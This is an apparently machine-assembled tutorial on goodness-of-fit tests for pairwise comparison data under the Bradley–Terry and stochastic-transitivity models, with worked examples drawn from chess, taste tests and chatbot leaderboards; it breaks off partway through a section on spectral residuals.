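# Testing whether pairwise comparison data fit a Bradley–Terry or a strongly stochastically transitive model

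## The Bradley–Terry model, stochastic transitivity and what a fit test asks

Pairwise comparison data record who won each contest between two items, such as two chess players, two wines in a tasting or two chatbot answers shown to a voter. People usually collect such data to build a ranking or a scale. The most common tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a single score and makes the chance that one item beats another depend only on the gap between their scores. This is a strong assumption and it can be false. Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker assumption that keeps a consistent order of strength but drops the scores. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a set of comparisons is compatible with the assumption the analyst wants to make.

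*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two uses in machine learning that depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption. On a chatbot leaderboard, the items are language models. Voters compare two models' answers to the same prompt, and the fit uses all the votes to give each model one score. In a reward model, which developers use to train a language model on human preferences, the items are single answers. Each answer gets a score given its prompt, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. Because one scoring function covers all prompts, a reward model can also predict preferences between answers that nobody has compared.

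### Win probabilities and counts

Given n items, p_ij is the probability that item i beats item j. If there are no ties and the order of presentation makes no difference, then p_ji = 1 − p_ij. These probabilities form an n-by-n matrix, and the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal determine the rest.

Nobody observes this matrix. An analyst has a table of counts, such as this one for three items A, B and C with k = 200 comparisons per pair:

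| Wins of the row item over the column item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 140 | 169 |
| B | 60 | – | 140 |
| C | 31 | 60 | – |

A won 70% of its contests with B, B won 70% against C, and A won 84.5% against C. The standard setup for such data treats every comparison of i with j as an independent draw with the same probability p_ij, so each count follows a binomial distribution. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) also uses this setup. These assumptions can fail in real data, regardless of whether scores can explain the probabilities. In football, for instance, a team's probability of beating the same opponent differs between home and away games.

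Pairwise comparison data often omit some pairs. The comparison graph has the items as vertices and an edge between each pair that was compared. This graph must be connected; otherwise there is no basis for placing all the items on one scale.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the product rule

In its original form the model gives each item i a positive strength π_i and sets

p_ij = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

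Dividing p_ij by p_ji gives the odds that i beats j, which come out as π_i / π_j. With the score s_i defined as the logarithm of π_i, the log-odds are

log(p_ij / p_ji) = s_i − s_j.

A score gap of zero means an even contest, a gap of about 0.85 means a 70% win rate, and a gap of about 1.69 means 84.5%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the model has n − 1 free parameters.

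The consequence that makes the model testable is the product rule. The odds of A over B are π_A/π_B and the odds of B over C are π_B/π_C. Multiply them, and π_B cancels:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C).

A win rate of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. If A beats B and B beats C at those odds, then under the Bradley–Terry model A must beat C at odds of 49 to 9, which is a win rate of 49/58, or 84.5%. The table above fits the model almost exactly. If A had won 150 or 185 of its 200 contests with C and the other results were the same, no set of scores would have reproduced all three rates.

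Conversely, suppose the product rule holds for every triple of items, and no probability is 0 or 1. Choose any item R as a reference and define s_i as the log-odds that i beats R. For any i and j, the rule makes the log-odds of i over j equal to the log-odds of i over R plus the log-odds of R over j, which is s_i − s_j. So the product rule on all triples is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this route back to Good in 1955. They also give an equivalent condition from Luce and Suppes (1965), that the loop "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must have the same probability as the loop in the opposite direction. Individual results can still form loops under the model, since upsets happen.

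### Origins

Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929, in a paper on rating chess players in tournaments where some pairs met more often than others. (Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, dates the paper to 1928.) He estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed results most probable. Two years earlier, the psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a model of comparative judgement with a Gaussian curve in place of Zermelo's. Little work followed in the field for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at Zermelo's model again in 1952, apparently without knowing of his paper. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* reprints the passage in which they advised readers to compare items on the logarithmic scale. Many papers call the model "Bradley–Terry–Luce", or BTL, because Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about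 choice that also covers menus of more than two options.

### Weaker assumptions

Thurstone's approach extends to a wider family of models in which each item has a fixed utility s_i, every comparison adds a fresh random disturbance to each item's utility, and the item with the larger total wins. If the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, then p_ij = F(s_i − s_j), where F depends only on their distribution. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) studies this family for a given F. Gaussian disturbances give Thurstone's model, and Gumbel disturbances make F the logistic function, which gives the Bradley–Terry model.

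The choice between these two curves matters little in most data. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A beats C 85.3% of the time under the Gaussian curve and 84.5% under the logistic. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar. Switching from the logistic to the Gaussian curve is therefore unlikely to remove a large misfit to Bradley–Terry.

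Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) uses neither F nor scores. It requires that if p_ij and p_jl are both at least 1/2, then p_il is at least as large as the larger of the two. If A is favoured over B, and B over C, then A must be at least as likely to beat C as it is to beat B, and at least as likely to beat C as B is. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) states the condition in terms of the matrix: when the items are sorted from strongest to weakest, the win probabilities must never fall from left to right along a row or rise down a column. (The two versions can disagree only where some pair is tied at exactly 1/2.) Any model with scores and an increasing F satisfies SST, because when s_A ≥ s_B ≥ s_C, the score gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C.

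Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) asks for less again: if p_ij and p_jl are both at least 1/2, then p_il is at least 1/2. The favourites in all the pairs must line up in one order, and the sizes of their advantages are free. Between the two lies moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires p_il to be at least as large as the smaller of p_ij and p_jl. Rastogi and colleagues set out the full nesting, in which every class contains the ones before it:

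Bradley–Terry ⊂ models with scores and some F ⊂ SST ⊂ moderate ⊂ WST ⊂ all win-probability matrices.

Three items are enough to tell most of these classes apart.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | A over C under the product rule | Bradley–Terry | SST | WST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 84.5% | yes | yes | yes |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 84.5% | no | yes | yes |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 84.5% | no | no | yes |
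| 60% | 60% | 40% | 69.2% | no | no | no |

The 70/70/70 case could arise quite simply, if 60% of voters picked at random and the other 40% always recognised the better item. Every favourite would then win 30% + 40% = 70% of the votes, however large its lead in quality. SST holds because 70% is no smaller than 70%. Bradley–Terry fails badly because it requires the loop "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" to have the same probability as its reverse, and in Luce and Suppes's terms the two probabilities are 0.147 and 0.063. No other strictly increasing F fits either, since A's gap over C would have to be wider than its gap over B yet give the same win rate. Shah and colleagues require only that F never decrease, which allows a flat F, equal to 0.7 for every positive gap, that reproduces the case.

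Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, gave early definitions of weak and strong stochastic transitivity, terms they credit to Vail. They also stated that for three alternatives SST is necessary and sufficient for a utility scale to exist, but the 70/70/70 example is a counterexample. On their definition of a utility scale, equal probabilities must correspond to equal differences in utility. The difference between A and C would then equal the difference between A and B, so B and C would have the same utility, although B beats C 70% of the time. Their statement holds if we exclude such ties.

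In the 70/70/60 case, A is the favourite against both rivals, and A, B, C is the only order that agrees with all the majorities. But A does worse against C than against B, as a tennis player might if one particular left-hander gave them trouble. In the 60/60/40 case, no order agrees with all the majorities, because A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C beats A 60% of the time, as in rock–paper–scissors.

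With four items, SST can hold even when no F works, flat or otherwise. In an example from Shah and colleagues, item 1 beats item 2 with probability 6/8 and item 3 beats item 4 with probability 5/8. Any score model must then place 1 further above 2 than it places 3 above 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both sides puts 1 further above 3 than 2 is above 4, so 1 should beat 3 at least as often as 2 beats 4. But in the example 1 beats 3 with probability 7/8, and 2 always beats 4. Shah and colleagues imagine buyers who always choose a car that is much more economical than the other and otherwise decide by comfort, so one number per car cannot represent both qualities. They also prove that for every n ≥ 4 there are SST matrices whose average squared distance from every score model stays above a constant that does not depend on n, so the misfit need not shrink as items are added.

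Older experiments on human decisions have tested whether real choices behave like this. Shah and colleagues quote Ballinger and colleagues, who reported in 1997 that their data soundly rejected all the parametric curves they tried, while SST "usually survives scrutiny". This is a good reason to test Bradley–Terry and SST separately, because data that fail Bradley–Terry may still justify a ranking.

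### What a test compares

The null hypothesis of a goodness-of-fit test is that the win probabilities belong to the class being tested. For Bradley–Terry, the null hypothesis is that some unspecified set of scores reproduces every p_ij, and the alternative is that no set does.

A Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a Type II error is failing to reject a false one. The power of a test is one minus the probability of a Type II error, and it depends on how far the true probabilities are from the model and on the number of comparisons. With five comparisons per pair, a test would usually fail to reject the model in the 70/70/70 case, so failing to reject the model on a small dataset is very weak evidence that it holds.

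No test can detect a very small departure from Bradley–Terry with a realistic amount of data. Makur and Singh therefore restrict the alternative hypothesis to matrices separated from the model by at least ε. Separation means the root-mean-square distance between the true win probabilities and the closest member of the class, or a quantity proportional to it. For 70/70/70, that distance is about six percentage points. They then add a test's worst-case probabilities of type I and type II error. Always accepting the null hypothesis, regardless of the data, gives a sum of 1. The critical threshold is the smallest ε at which some test keeps the sum at or below 1/2, a cut-off they acknowledge is arbitrary.

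The natural comparison for Bradley–Terry is the saturated model, which has one free probability for every pair and so matches the observed win rates exactly. With three items, the saturated model has three free parameters and Bradley–Terry has two. The difference is the one constraint that Bradley–Terry imposes, the product rule for the single triple. With 100 items, the saturated model has 4,950 free parameters and Bradley–Terry has 99. A test of Bradley–Terry checks whether the saturated model fits the counts better by more than chance would produce if the scores alone determined the win probabilities.

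When some pairs were never compared, the saturated model has one free parameter for each pair that was. Suppose voters compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The Bradley–Terry model also has two free parameters here, so it fits any two win rates perfectly and there is nothing to test. In general, the product rule can fail only if the comparisons form a loop. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) restricts its null hypothesis to the observed pairs, because no data can show whether the probability for an uncompared pair follows the model.

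SST is defined by inequalities. A matrix that satisfies them all strictly can change slightly in any direction and still satisfy them, so SST has as many free parameters as the saturated model. Testing it therefore requires methods that don't rely on counting parameters.

### Why a good ranking or high accuracy does not show fit

In a balanced design, where every pair meets equally often, a ranking that looks right is no evidence for the Bradley–Terry model, though people who use its scores often cite it in their defense. Zermelo proved, as Glickman recounts, that maximum likelihood then ranks the items by their total wins, so the fitted ranking matches the win totals whether or not the product rule holds.

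A Bradley–Terry model can rank items correctly and still get every win rate wrong. In the 70/70/70 case, with equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted win rates are about 64%, 64% and 76%. Each is off by about six points, but the order A, B, C is right. Predictive accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the predicted winner wins, doesn't suffer either, because it depends only on which side of 50% each prediction falls. The fitted model picks the true favourite in each pair and is right 70% of the time, the best anyone could do even knowing the true probabilities. Accuracy is also the best possible in the 70/70/60 case, where even SST is false and the fit puts A over C at about 70% when the true rate is 60%.

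A cycle makes the fit more misleading and is no easier to see. With 60/60/40 and a balanced schedule, each item wins half of its contests, so the fit gives all three the same score. A leaderboard would show three equally good models, even though every pair has a clear favourite. If most contests were A against B or B against C, the fit would put A on top. Other schedules would put B or C on top, even with the same voters and preferences.

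The ranking can also depend on how the analyst estimates the scores. Makur and Singh use a spectral method, which computes the scores from the long-run behaviour of a random walk over the items. They prove that a departure from Bradley–Terry of order 1/√n, which is small when the number of items n is large, is enough to make the model's ranking disagree with the Borda ranking (items sorted by average win rate).

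A measure that rewards accurate probabilities, such as log loss, does better than accuracy, though perhaps by less than one would hope. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a prediction gave to the actual winner. In the 70/70/70 case, the average log loss is 0.619 for the Bradley–Terry fit and 0.611 for the true probabilities. An analyst who computed only the Bradley–Terry figure could not tell from it that anything was wrong.

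## Preparing the data and running a chi-square test

### Loops and degrees of freedom

Only loops in the comparison graph can contradict the Bradley–Terry model, so the test's degrees of freedom equal the number of independent checks the loops provide. A connected graph with n items and E compared pairs contains a spanning tree, which is a set of n − 1 pairs that links all the items without forming a loop. If one item is given a score of zero, each observed win rate in the tree determines the score of one more item, and the resulting scores reproduce all n − 1 win rates exactly. Each pair outside the tree closes a loop. The scores already imply a win rate for that pair, and the observed win rate may differ from it. There are E − (n − 1) such pairs, so the test has E − (n − 1) degrees of freedom.

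When every pair of the n items is compared, the test has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, which is 1 for three items, 36 for ten and 4,851 for a hundred. A tree has none, so a company that compares ten new drinks only with its current one can't test the model, however many tastings it runs. A pair that lies on no loop contributes nothing to the test, even if the graph has many loops elsewhere, so the model always perfectly fits the results of a new item that has been compared with only one other.

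Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, obtain the same count for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as winning margins, and prove that their fit statistic is zero when the compared pairs form a tree. They also state that a departure is detectable only if the compared pairs include an inconsistent triangle, meaning three items whose differences do not add up. This condition seems too strict, because four items compared only in a ring (A–B, B–C, C–D, D–A) form no triangle, yet the formula leaves 4 − 3 = 1 degree of freedom. A test can reject the model if the log-odds around the ring do not sum to zero.

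### Ties

A binomial count has only two outcomes, so the analyst must decide what to do with ties before testing. The usual options are to drop them, to count each as half a win for both sides, or to model them. Davidson's model, from 1970, makes the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a tie proportional to

π_i, π_j and ν√(π_i π_j),

where π_i is the strength of item i and ν is a tie parameter that all pairs share. Ties then occur most often between equal items. Agresti (1992) lists two related models, by Glenn and David in 1960 and by Rao and Kupper in 1967.

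In Davidson's model, among votes that aren't ties, the odds that i beats j are π_i to π_j, the same as in Bradley–Terry. Dropping the ties therefore loses some data but preserves the product rule, and it is the simplest choice for testing that rule.

Half wins cause two problems. If A is nine times as strong as B, B is nine times as strong as C, and ν is 1, then A's share of the points is 80.8% against B and 94.0% against C, and B's share against C is also 80.8%. The product rule applied to the two 80.8% shares gives 94.6% for A against C. The discrepancy is small, but with enough votes it would lead the analyst to reject a model whose scores are good. The second problem is usually larger and makes rejection less likely. A comparison that can end in half a point varies less than a coin toss. Between even opponents, the variance falls in proportion to the share of ties, so with 40% ties a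 chi-square statistic that uses binomial variances comes out about 40% too small.

Butler (1997), in *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression*, found this effect in tests of whether all teams are equally strong. For ten equal teams, with each pair meeting four times, the 5% cut-off for the sum of squared deviations of the teams' points from their mean is about 169 if games cannot end in a tie, and about 68 if 60% of them do. A test that used the cut-off of 169 in a league with 60% ties would almost never reject equal strength.

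Davidson's model lets the analyst test the ties as well. Each pair has three possible outcomes and therefore two free probabilities. The model fits n − 1 free scores and ν, which leaves 2E − n degrees of freedom. A rejection may mean only that some pairs tie more often than a single ν allows. Butler shows that maximum likelihood in this model matches each item's expected points to its observed points, with a tie worth half a point. Counting a tie as half a point is therefore correct for estimating the scores under Davidson's model, even though it gives the wrong variance for a binomial test.

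How ties are handled can change an estimate noticeably. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two language models' answers. For pairs of versions of the same model, they estimated a decisiveness multiplier, which scales the score gap. It was 1.37 with ties dropped, 1.21 under Davidson's model with every tie counted, and 1.19 with ties counted as half wins.

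### Order effects

A home team has an advantage, and a taster may favour whichever sample comes first. These effects can produce a false cycle if the schedule is unbalanced. For example, suppose three items are equally good, but the one presented first wins 60% of the time. If A is always presented before B, B before C, and C before A, the counts will show A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 60% of the time.

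A schedule balanced between home and away games can make the chi-square statistic too small. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, developed a chi-square test for Thurstone's model and tried it on the 1948 American League baseball season, in which eight teams played each other about 22 times. The statistic was 14.78 on 21 degrees of freedom, a good fit, and further baseball data usually fitted too well. One suggested reason was the mixing of home and away games. If a team wins 75% of its games against an opponent at one ground and 25% at the other, it wins half overall, but the variance of its wins over k games is 3k/16, compared with k/4 for a binomial count with probability 1/2. The chi-square statistic would then be a quarter too small on average.

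Entering each pair in two rows, one for each order, and adding a parameter h fixes both problems. The log-odds that i beats j when i comes first are then h + s_i − s_j, and h uses one degree of freedom.

### Thin pairs and infinite scores

Pairs with very few votes distort the statistic. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reports Dykstra's suggestion to leave such pairs out of the sum and subtract one degree of freedom for each. Removing them before fitting is cleaner, provided the graph is still connected and E is recounted. This loses little power because, as Singh and Davidov point out, when counts are very uneven, every pair adds about one degree of freedom but the heavily compared pairs supply nearly all the power. The threshold is a judgement call, so it helps to try more than one. Bakshi and colleagues kept Arena pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, and raising the minimum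 to 200 changed their multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.44.

Some data sets have no finite maximum-likelihood scores. An item that won every contest gets an infinite score, because raising its score always improves the fit. The same happens between groups, as in Bradley's example of a taste test in which two products always beat the other two. *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* (2023) cites Ford's result that a unique finite solution exists if the graph of wins is strongly connected, meaning that however one divides the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten some item in the other.

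To keep the scores finite, Butler adds a fictitious team that ties once with every real team. As he acknowledges, the resulting scores no longer maximise the likelihood of the real data. A fit test that uses this method therefore needs a simulated reference distribution, with the same fictitious team included in every simulation.

### Votes by the same person

The binomial distribution assumes independent votes, but repeat voters can make the variance larger or smaller than it would be under independence. If each voter judges the same pair five times and any two of those votes have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the count is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times the binomial value, and a true model will fail the test too often. If each voter instead judges every pair among three equal items once and never produces a loop, the votes around the triangle vary much less than independent votes would.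 The chi-square statistic then averages 1/3 instead of 1, and a false model will pass too easily.

Pooling can also hide disagreement between people about which items are better. Bradley retells an experiment in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times per pair. The pooled data gave a chi-square of 1.07 on 2 degrees of freedom for differences between the diets, which looks like no preference. But the test that allows each judge separate scores gave a total of 9.58 on 4 degrees of freedom. Subtracting the pooled value leaves about 8.5 on 2 for disagreement between the judges (p ≈ 0.014, which is rough with only five votes per pair). The first judge had chosen diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second had chosen it in seven.

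If the data identify the voters, the safest way to compute standard errors is to resample whole voters, each with all their votes. Bakshi and colleagues do this as one of their checks. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) reviews models that account for dependence among votes by the same voter.

### Computing the two statistics

With the table of counts ready, the analyst fits the scores by maximum likelihood. The classical algorithm starts with equal strengths and repeatedly replaces each π_i with

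(wins of i) / Σ_j k_ij / (π_i + π_j),

where k_ij is the number of comparisons of i with j and the division by the whole sum comes last. Bradley reports that about ten rounds usually give four correct decimals. The same fit is available in any software for logistic regression. Each pair is one row, with +1 in the column for item i, −1 in the column for item j and zeros elsewhere.

The fitted scores give a fitted probability p̂_ij for every pair and an expected number of wins k_ij p̂_ij. At the maximum, each item's total expected wins equal its actual wins, so any misfit must show up in how those wins spread over opponents. Two statistics measure it. Write w_ij for the number of times i beat j. Pearson's statistic has one term for each compared pair:

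X² = Σ (w_ij − k_ij p̂_ij)² / (k_ij p̂_ij (1 − p̂_ij)).

The likelihood-ratio statistic, which Bradley proposed for this purpose in 1954 and Dykstra extended to unequal counts in 1960, compares the fitted model with the saturated one:

G² = 2 Σ w_ij log(w_ij / (k_ij p̂_ij)).

Here the sum has two terms per pair, one for each side's wins, and a term with w_ij = 0 counts as zero. If the model holds and the counts are large, both statistics approximately follow a chi-square distribution with E − (n − 1) degrees of freedom. The p-value is the probability that a draw from this distribution exceeds the observed value.

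Bradley's main example is a taste test of four variants of a product, with 372 judgements in all. Nobody compared the third variant with the fourth, so there are five pairs. Four items have three free scores, which leaves 5 − 3 = 2 degrees of freedom. G² is 2.02 and X² is 2.00, with p about 0.36, so the test gives no reason to doubt the model. A separate test of whether all four variants are equally popular gives a statistic of 103.06 on 3 degrees of freedom, so the variants clearly differ.

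Software often labels G² "residual deviance". *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, the guide to an R package, fits a Bradley–Terry model to citation counts between four statistics journals and gets a residual deviance of 4.293 on 3 degrees of freedom, a p-value of about 0.23. The residual deviance can be used to test fit only when the data have one row per pair. With one row per vote, the program compares the model with one that predicts every vote perfectly.

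### The 70/70/70 case with 100 votes per pair

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 70 of 100 comparisons. A has 140 wins, B has 100 and C has 60. By symmetry, B's score can be 0, A's s and C's −s. Matching A's expected wins to 140 requires

1/(1 + e^(−s)) + 1/(1 + e^(−2s)) = 1.4,

and the solution is s ≈ 0.576.

| Pair | Observed wins | Expected wins | Part of X² | Part of G² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
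| A over B | 70 | 64.0 | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| B over C | 70 | 64.0 | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| A over C | 70 | 76.0 | 1.96 | 1.87 |

The unrounded columns add up to X² = 5.08 and G² = 5.06. Three pairs and three items leave 1 degree of freedom, so both statistics give p ≈ 0.024. The analyst rejects Bradley–Terry at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. With the same win rates and only 50 votes per pair, X² would be half as large and p would be 0.11.

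The same counts are no evidence against SST, because the observed rates satisfy it and no other SST matrix could make the data more probable.

### Residuals by pair and by cycle

A significant chi-square statistic doesn't show where the misfit is. Pearson residuals divide each pair's difference between observed and expected wins by its binomial standard deviation. In the example they are 1.25, 1.25 and −1.40. None would look remarkable by itself, because the scores were fitted to the same data, which makes the differences smaller. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation after fitting corrects for this. All three residuals then have an absolute value of 2.25, the square root of X², because there is only one degree of freedom. The misfit is therefore in the loop as a whole, and no calculation on these counts can assign it to A–B, B–C or A–C.

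It makes sense, then, to look at loops directly. For a triangle, compute

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A),

which is zero under Bradley–Terry. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of 1/wins + 1/losses over the three pairs. In the example the sum is 0.847 and the standard error is 0.378, a ratio of 2.24, in close agreement with the chi-square test. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, use the standard name "curl" for this sum. They split the log-odds of all pairs into a part that comes from scores and a part that comes from cycles. When every pair meets, triangles account for all of the cyclic part. In an incomplete graph the triangles can all be consistent while a longer loop is not, as in the ring of four.

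Ten items form 120 triangles, but only 36 are independent, and one odd pair affects all eight triangles that contain it. Listing only the triangles that include a chosen reference item avoids double counting and leaves exactly (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 of them. With dozens of triangles, a few large ratios will arise by chance, so the list is only a guide to where to look until it is corrected for multiple testing. Counting rock–paper–scissors triangles can't replace this check, because the 70/70/70 data contain none and still don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

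In Bradley's experience with food and consumer tests, the model usually fitted well. Where it didn't, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, so this is worth checking for when the fit is poor.

### When the chi-square reference fails

The chi-square distribution is an approximation for large counts in each pair. A large total number of votes doesn't guarantee it.

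Suppose 100 items have equal strength and each pair receives five votes, almost 25,000 votes in all. At the true probability of 1/2, each pair contributes about 1.16 to G² on average, but the chi-square approximation assumes 1. This small excess adds up over 4,950 pairs. G² averages roughly 5,650, well above the 5% cut-off of about 5,014 for 4,851 degrees of freedom, so the analyst would reject a true Bradley–Terry model almost every time.

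Pearson's X² is safer here because, at the true probabilities, each term averages exactly 1 whatever the number of votes. However, it is less reliable for lopsided pairs. If the fitted probability is 99% and the pair met ten times, a single upset adds 8.2 to X². Such an upset has nearly a 10% chance, but a chi-square variable with 1 degree of freedom exceeds 8.2 only 0.4% of the time. The same upset adds 2.9 to G².

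With one vote per pair, G² depends only on each item's total wins and the schedule, so it gives no further information about fit. Each item's expected and actual total wins are equal at the maximum of the likelihood, so the fitted scores completely determine G². To test fit, the analyst needs repeated votes on the same pairs, or a test that doesn't compare the model with a separate rate for every pair.

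The parametric bootstrap handles most of the other cases. It replaces the chi-square distribution with simulated data for which the Bradley–Terry model is true.

1. Fit the model to the real counts. Keep the fitted probabilities and the value of X² or G².
2. For every compared pair, draw a new number of wins from a binomial distribution with the real number of comparisons and the fitted probability.
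3. Fit the model again, to the simulated counts, and compute the statistic from the new fitted probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 1,999.
5. Count the simulated statistics that are at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by 2,000. The result is the p-value.

The refit in step 3 is essential. Without it, the simulated statistics come out too large, because the model's parameters were fitted to the real data but not to the simulated data. In the 70/70/70 case, the simulated statistics would follow a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom instead of 1, and the p-value would rise from 0.024 to about 0.17.

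The simulation should copy the rest of the analysis, so if the real fit includes an order effect, the simulated votes should too. Fixed numbers of comparisons make it harder to copy a schedule that depends on earlier results, as in a Swiss chess tournament, where players with similar scores meet in the next round. A faithful simulation would apply the pairing rule round by round. The bootstrap also doesn't correct for dependence between the real votes, because it draws simulated votes independently. For data with many items and few votes each, Makur and Singh developed a spectral statistic with proven error guarantees.

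### Correcting for overdispersion

Overdispersion means that the counts vary more than they would if votes were independent and each pair had one fixed probability. The standard correction in regression analysis estimates the excess as φ = X² / (degrees of freedom) and divides the test statistic by it. This is circular for the overall test of fit, because dividing X² by φ always gives the degrees of freedom. That is about the average value for a model that fits, so the corrected test can never reject. Overdispersion and a failure of the product rule raise X² in the same way, and the count table alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

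The analyst therefore needs an estimate of φ that doesn't involve the scores. If the votes are recorded with dates or voter identities, the analyst can split the votes on each pair into batches, keeping each person's votes together, and measure how much the batches vary around that pair's observed win rate. Misfit to Bradley–Terry doesn't affect this measure, because each pair has its own rate. Dividing X² by this estimate gives a meaningful test, but a single φ assumes the same excess variation for every pair and doesn't account for dependence between one voter's judgements of different pairs.

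A ratio below 1 is also informative. Mosteller's baseball statistic gives 14.78/21 = 0.70, close to the 0.75 that his home-and-away example would produce. But with 21 degrees of freedom, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.3, so one season isn't enough to distinguish 0.75 from 1.

The usual correction does work for a test of a few extra parameters, because φ can then be estimated from the misfit left after those parameters are added. Bakshi and colleagues divide a likelihood-ratio statistic of 177.6 on 3 degrees of freedom by 1.71 and still get 104. The correction is probably too cautious if part of the remaining misfit is structure they did not model.

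### Testing against a named alternative

The tests so far are omnibus tests, whose alternative hypothesis allows any win probabilities. A targeted test checks for one way the Bradley–Terry model might fail, which the analyst represents by adding a few parameters. To measure how much they improve the fit, the analyst fits the model with and without them and subtracts the smaller G² from the larger. If Bradley–Terry is true, the difference approximately follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are extra parameters.

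The gain in power comes from having fewer degrees of freedom, which reduces the chance variation in the test statistic. Suppose each of ten items is compared with every other, and the true departure from the model raises the expected value of G² by 10. The omnibus test has 36 degrees of freedom and rejects the model at the 5% level about 30% of the time. If a single parameter captures the whole departure, a test of that parameter has 1 degree of freedom and rejects about 89% of the time.

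A targeted test is also more reliable when some pairs have few comparisons, because the saturated model cancels in the subtraction and only the extra parameters need enough data. *Likelihood ratio tests in random graph models with increasing dimensions* proves chi-square limits of this kind for the Bradley–Terry model as the number of items grows. Its hypotheses are about the scores, such as whether a fixed set of items has equal strength. They assume that the model holds, so the results do not justify the chi-square reference for the omnibus test.

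Bakshi and colleagues' test is a clear case. They suspected that people separate similar language models more sharply than the scores imply. Before using any votes, they labelled each pair as two versions of one model, two sizes from one generation, two models from one lab, or unrelated. They then set

log-odds(i over j) = m (s_i − s_j),

with m = 1 for unrelated pairs and a free multiplier for each of the other three labels. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which all the multipliers are 1. The 177.6 on 3 degrees of freedom is the improvement from these three parameters, on 2,650 pairs and 1.14 million decisive votes. A free multiplier for every pair would have been no use, since it amounts to one parameter per pair and so back to the saturated model.

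The older literature also has targeted tests. The comparison of the two pork judges has (number of groups − 1) × (n − 1) degrees of freedom, and the test for the order effect h has 1. Butler develops a less specific test, which checks whether the misfit depends on how one-sided a contest is. He sorts the comparisons by fitted probability and keeps a running total of observed minus expected wins. In the 70/70/70 case, this would detect that the close contests are more decisive than the model predicts and the lopsided one is less decisive. If the misfit comes from particular match-ups scattered over the whole range of probabilities, the differences largely cancel.

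If a targeted test's extra parameters don't match the way the model fails, the test rejects no more often than by chance, however badly the model fails. The omnibus test can miss failures too. Mosteller notes that it is unlikely to detect a single item whose appeal varies much more than the others' if that item lies near the middle of the scale. Running both tests is reasonable if the analyst chooses the targeted alternative before seeing the data. An analyst who picks out a group of items because its residuals look odd, then tests that group on the same votes, will get a p-value that is too small.

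## Tests with error guarantees for many items

The bootstrap gives no bound on the probability of missing a real departure. Makur and Singh prove bounds on both error probabilities of their spectral test, which needs only two comparisons per pair if the comparison graph is good enough. Their later test, based on maximum likelihood, also covers Thurstone's model and other choices of F.

### A random walk towards the winners

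A marker moves among the items in a random walk. At each step, it moves from its current item i to an opponent j with probability p_ji/d, and otherwise stays at i, so it tends to move to opponents that beat i. The constant d only slows the walk. Makur and Singh set it to twice the largest number of opponents any item has, so that the marker stays where it is at least half the time.

This walk is a Markov chain, meaning the next move depends only on where the marker is now. The marker often arrives at a strong item and seldom leaves it. In the long run, it is on item i for a fixed share π_i of the time, which is the chain's stationary probability for that item.

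A chain is reversible if, between every two items, the marker moves equally often in both directions:

π_i p_ji = π_j p_ij.

When p_ij + p_ji = 1, this happens exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Suppose first that the model holds with strengths α_i. Shares proportional to α_i then make both sides of the equation proportional to α_i α_j / (α_i + α_j), so the traffic balances between every two items. Balanced traffic keeps the shares constant, so these are the stationary probabilities. Conversely, suppose the chain is reversible. Replacing p_ji with 1 − p_ij and solving for p_ij gives

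p_ij = π_i / (π_i + π_j),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with π_i as the strength.

The condition p_ij + p_ji = 1 can fail when the order of presentation matters. Makur and Singh treat "i against j" and "j against i" as separate comparisons, which allows for cases where, for instance, the first-named team plays at home. If all teams are equally good and home teams win 60% of the time, the chain is reversible because the flow between every two teams is equal in both directions. The Bradley–Terry model is still false, because no set of scores gives the home side an advantage.

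### Residuals in the 70/70/70 case

Both kinds of failure show up in one residual for each pair:

r_ij = (π_i + π_j) p_ij − π_i.

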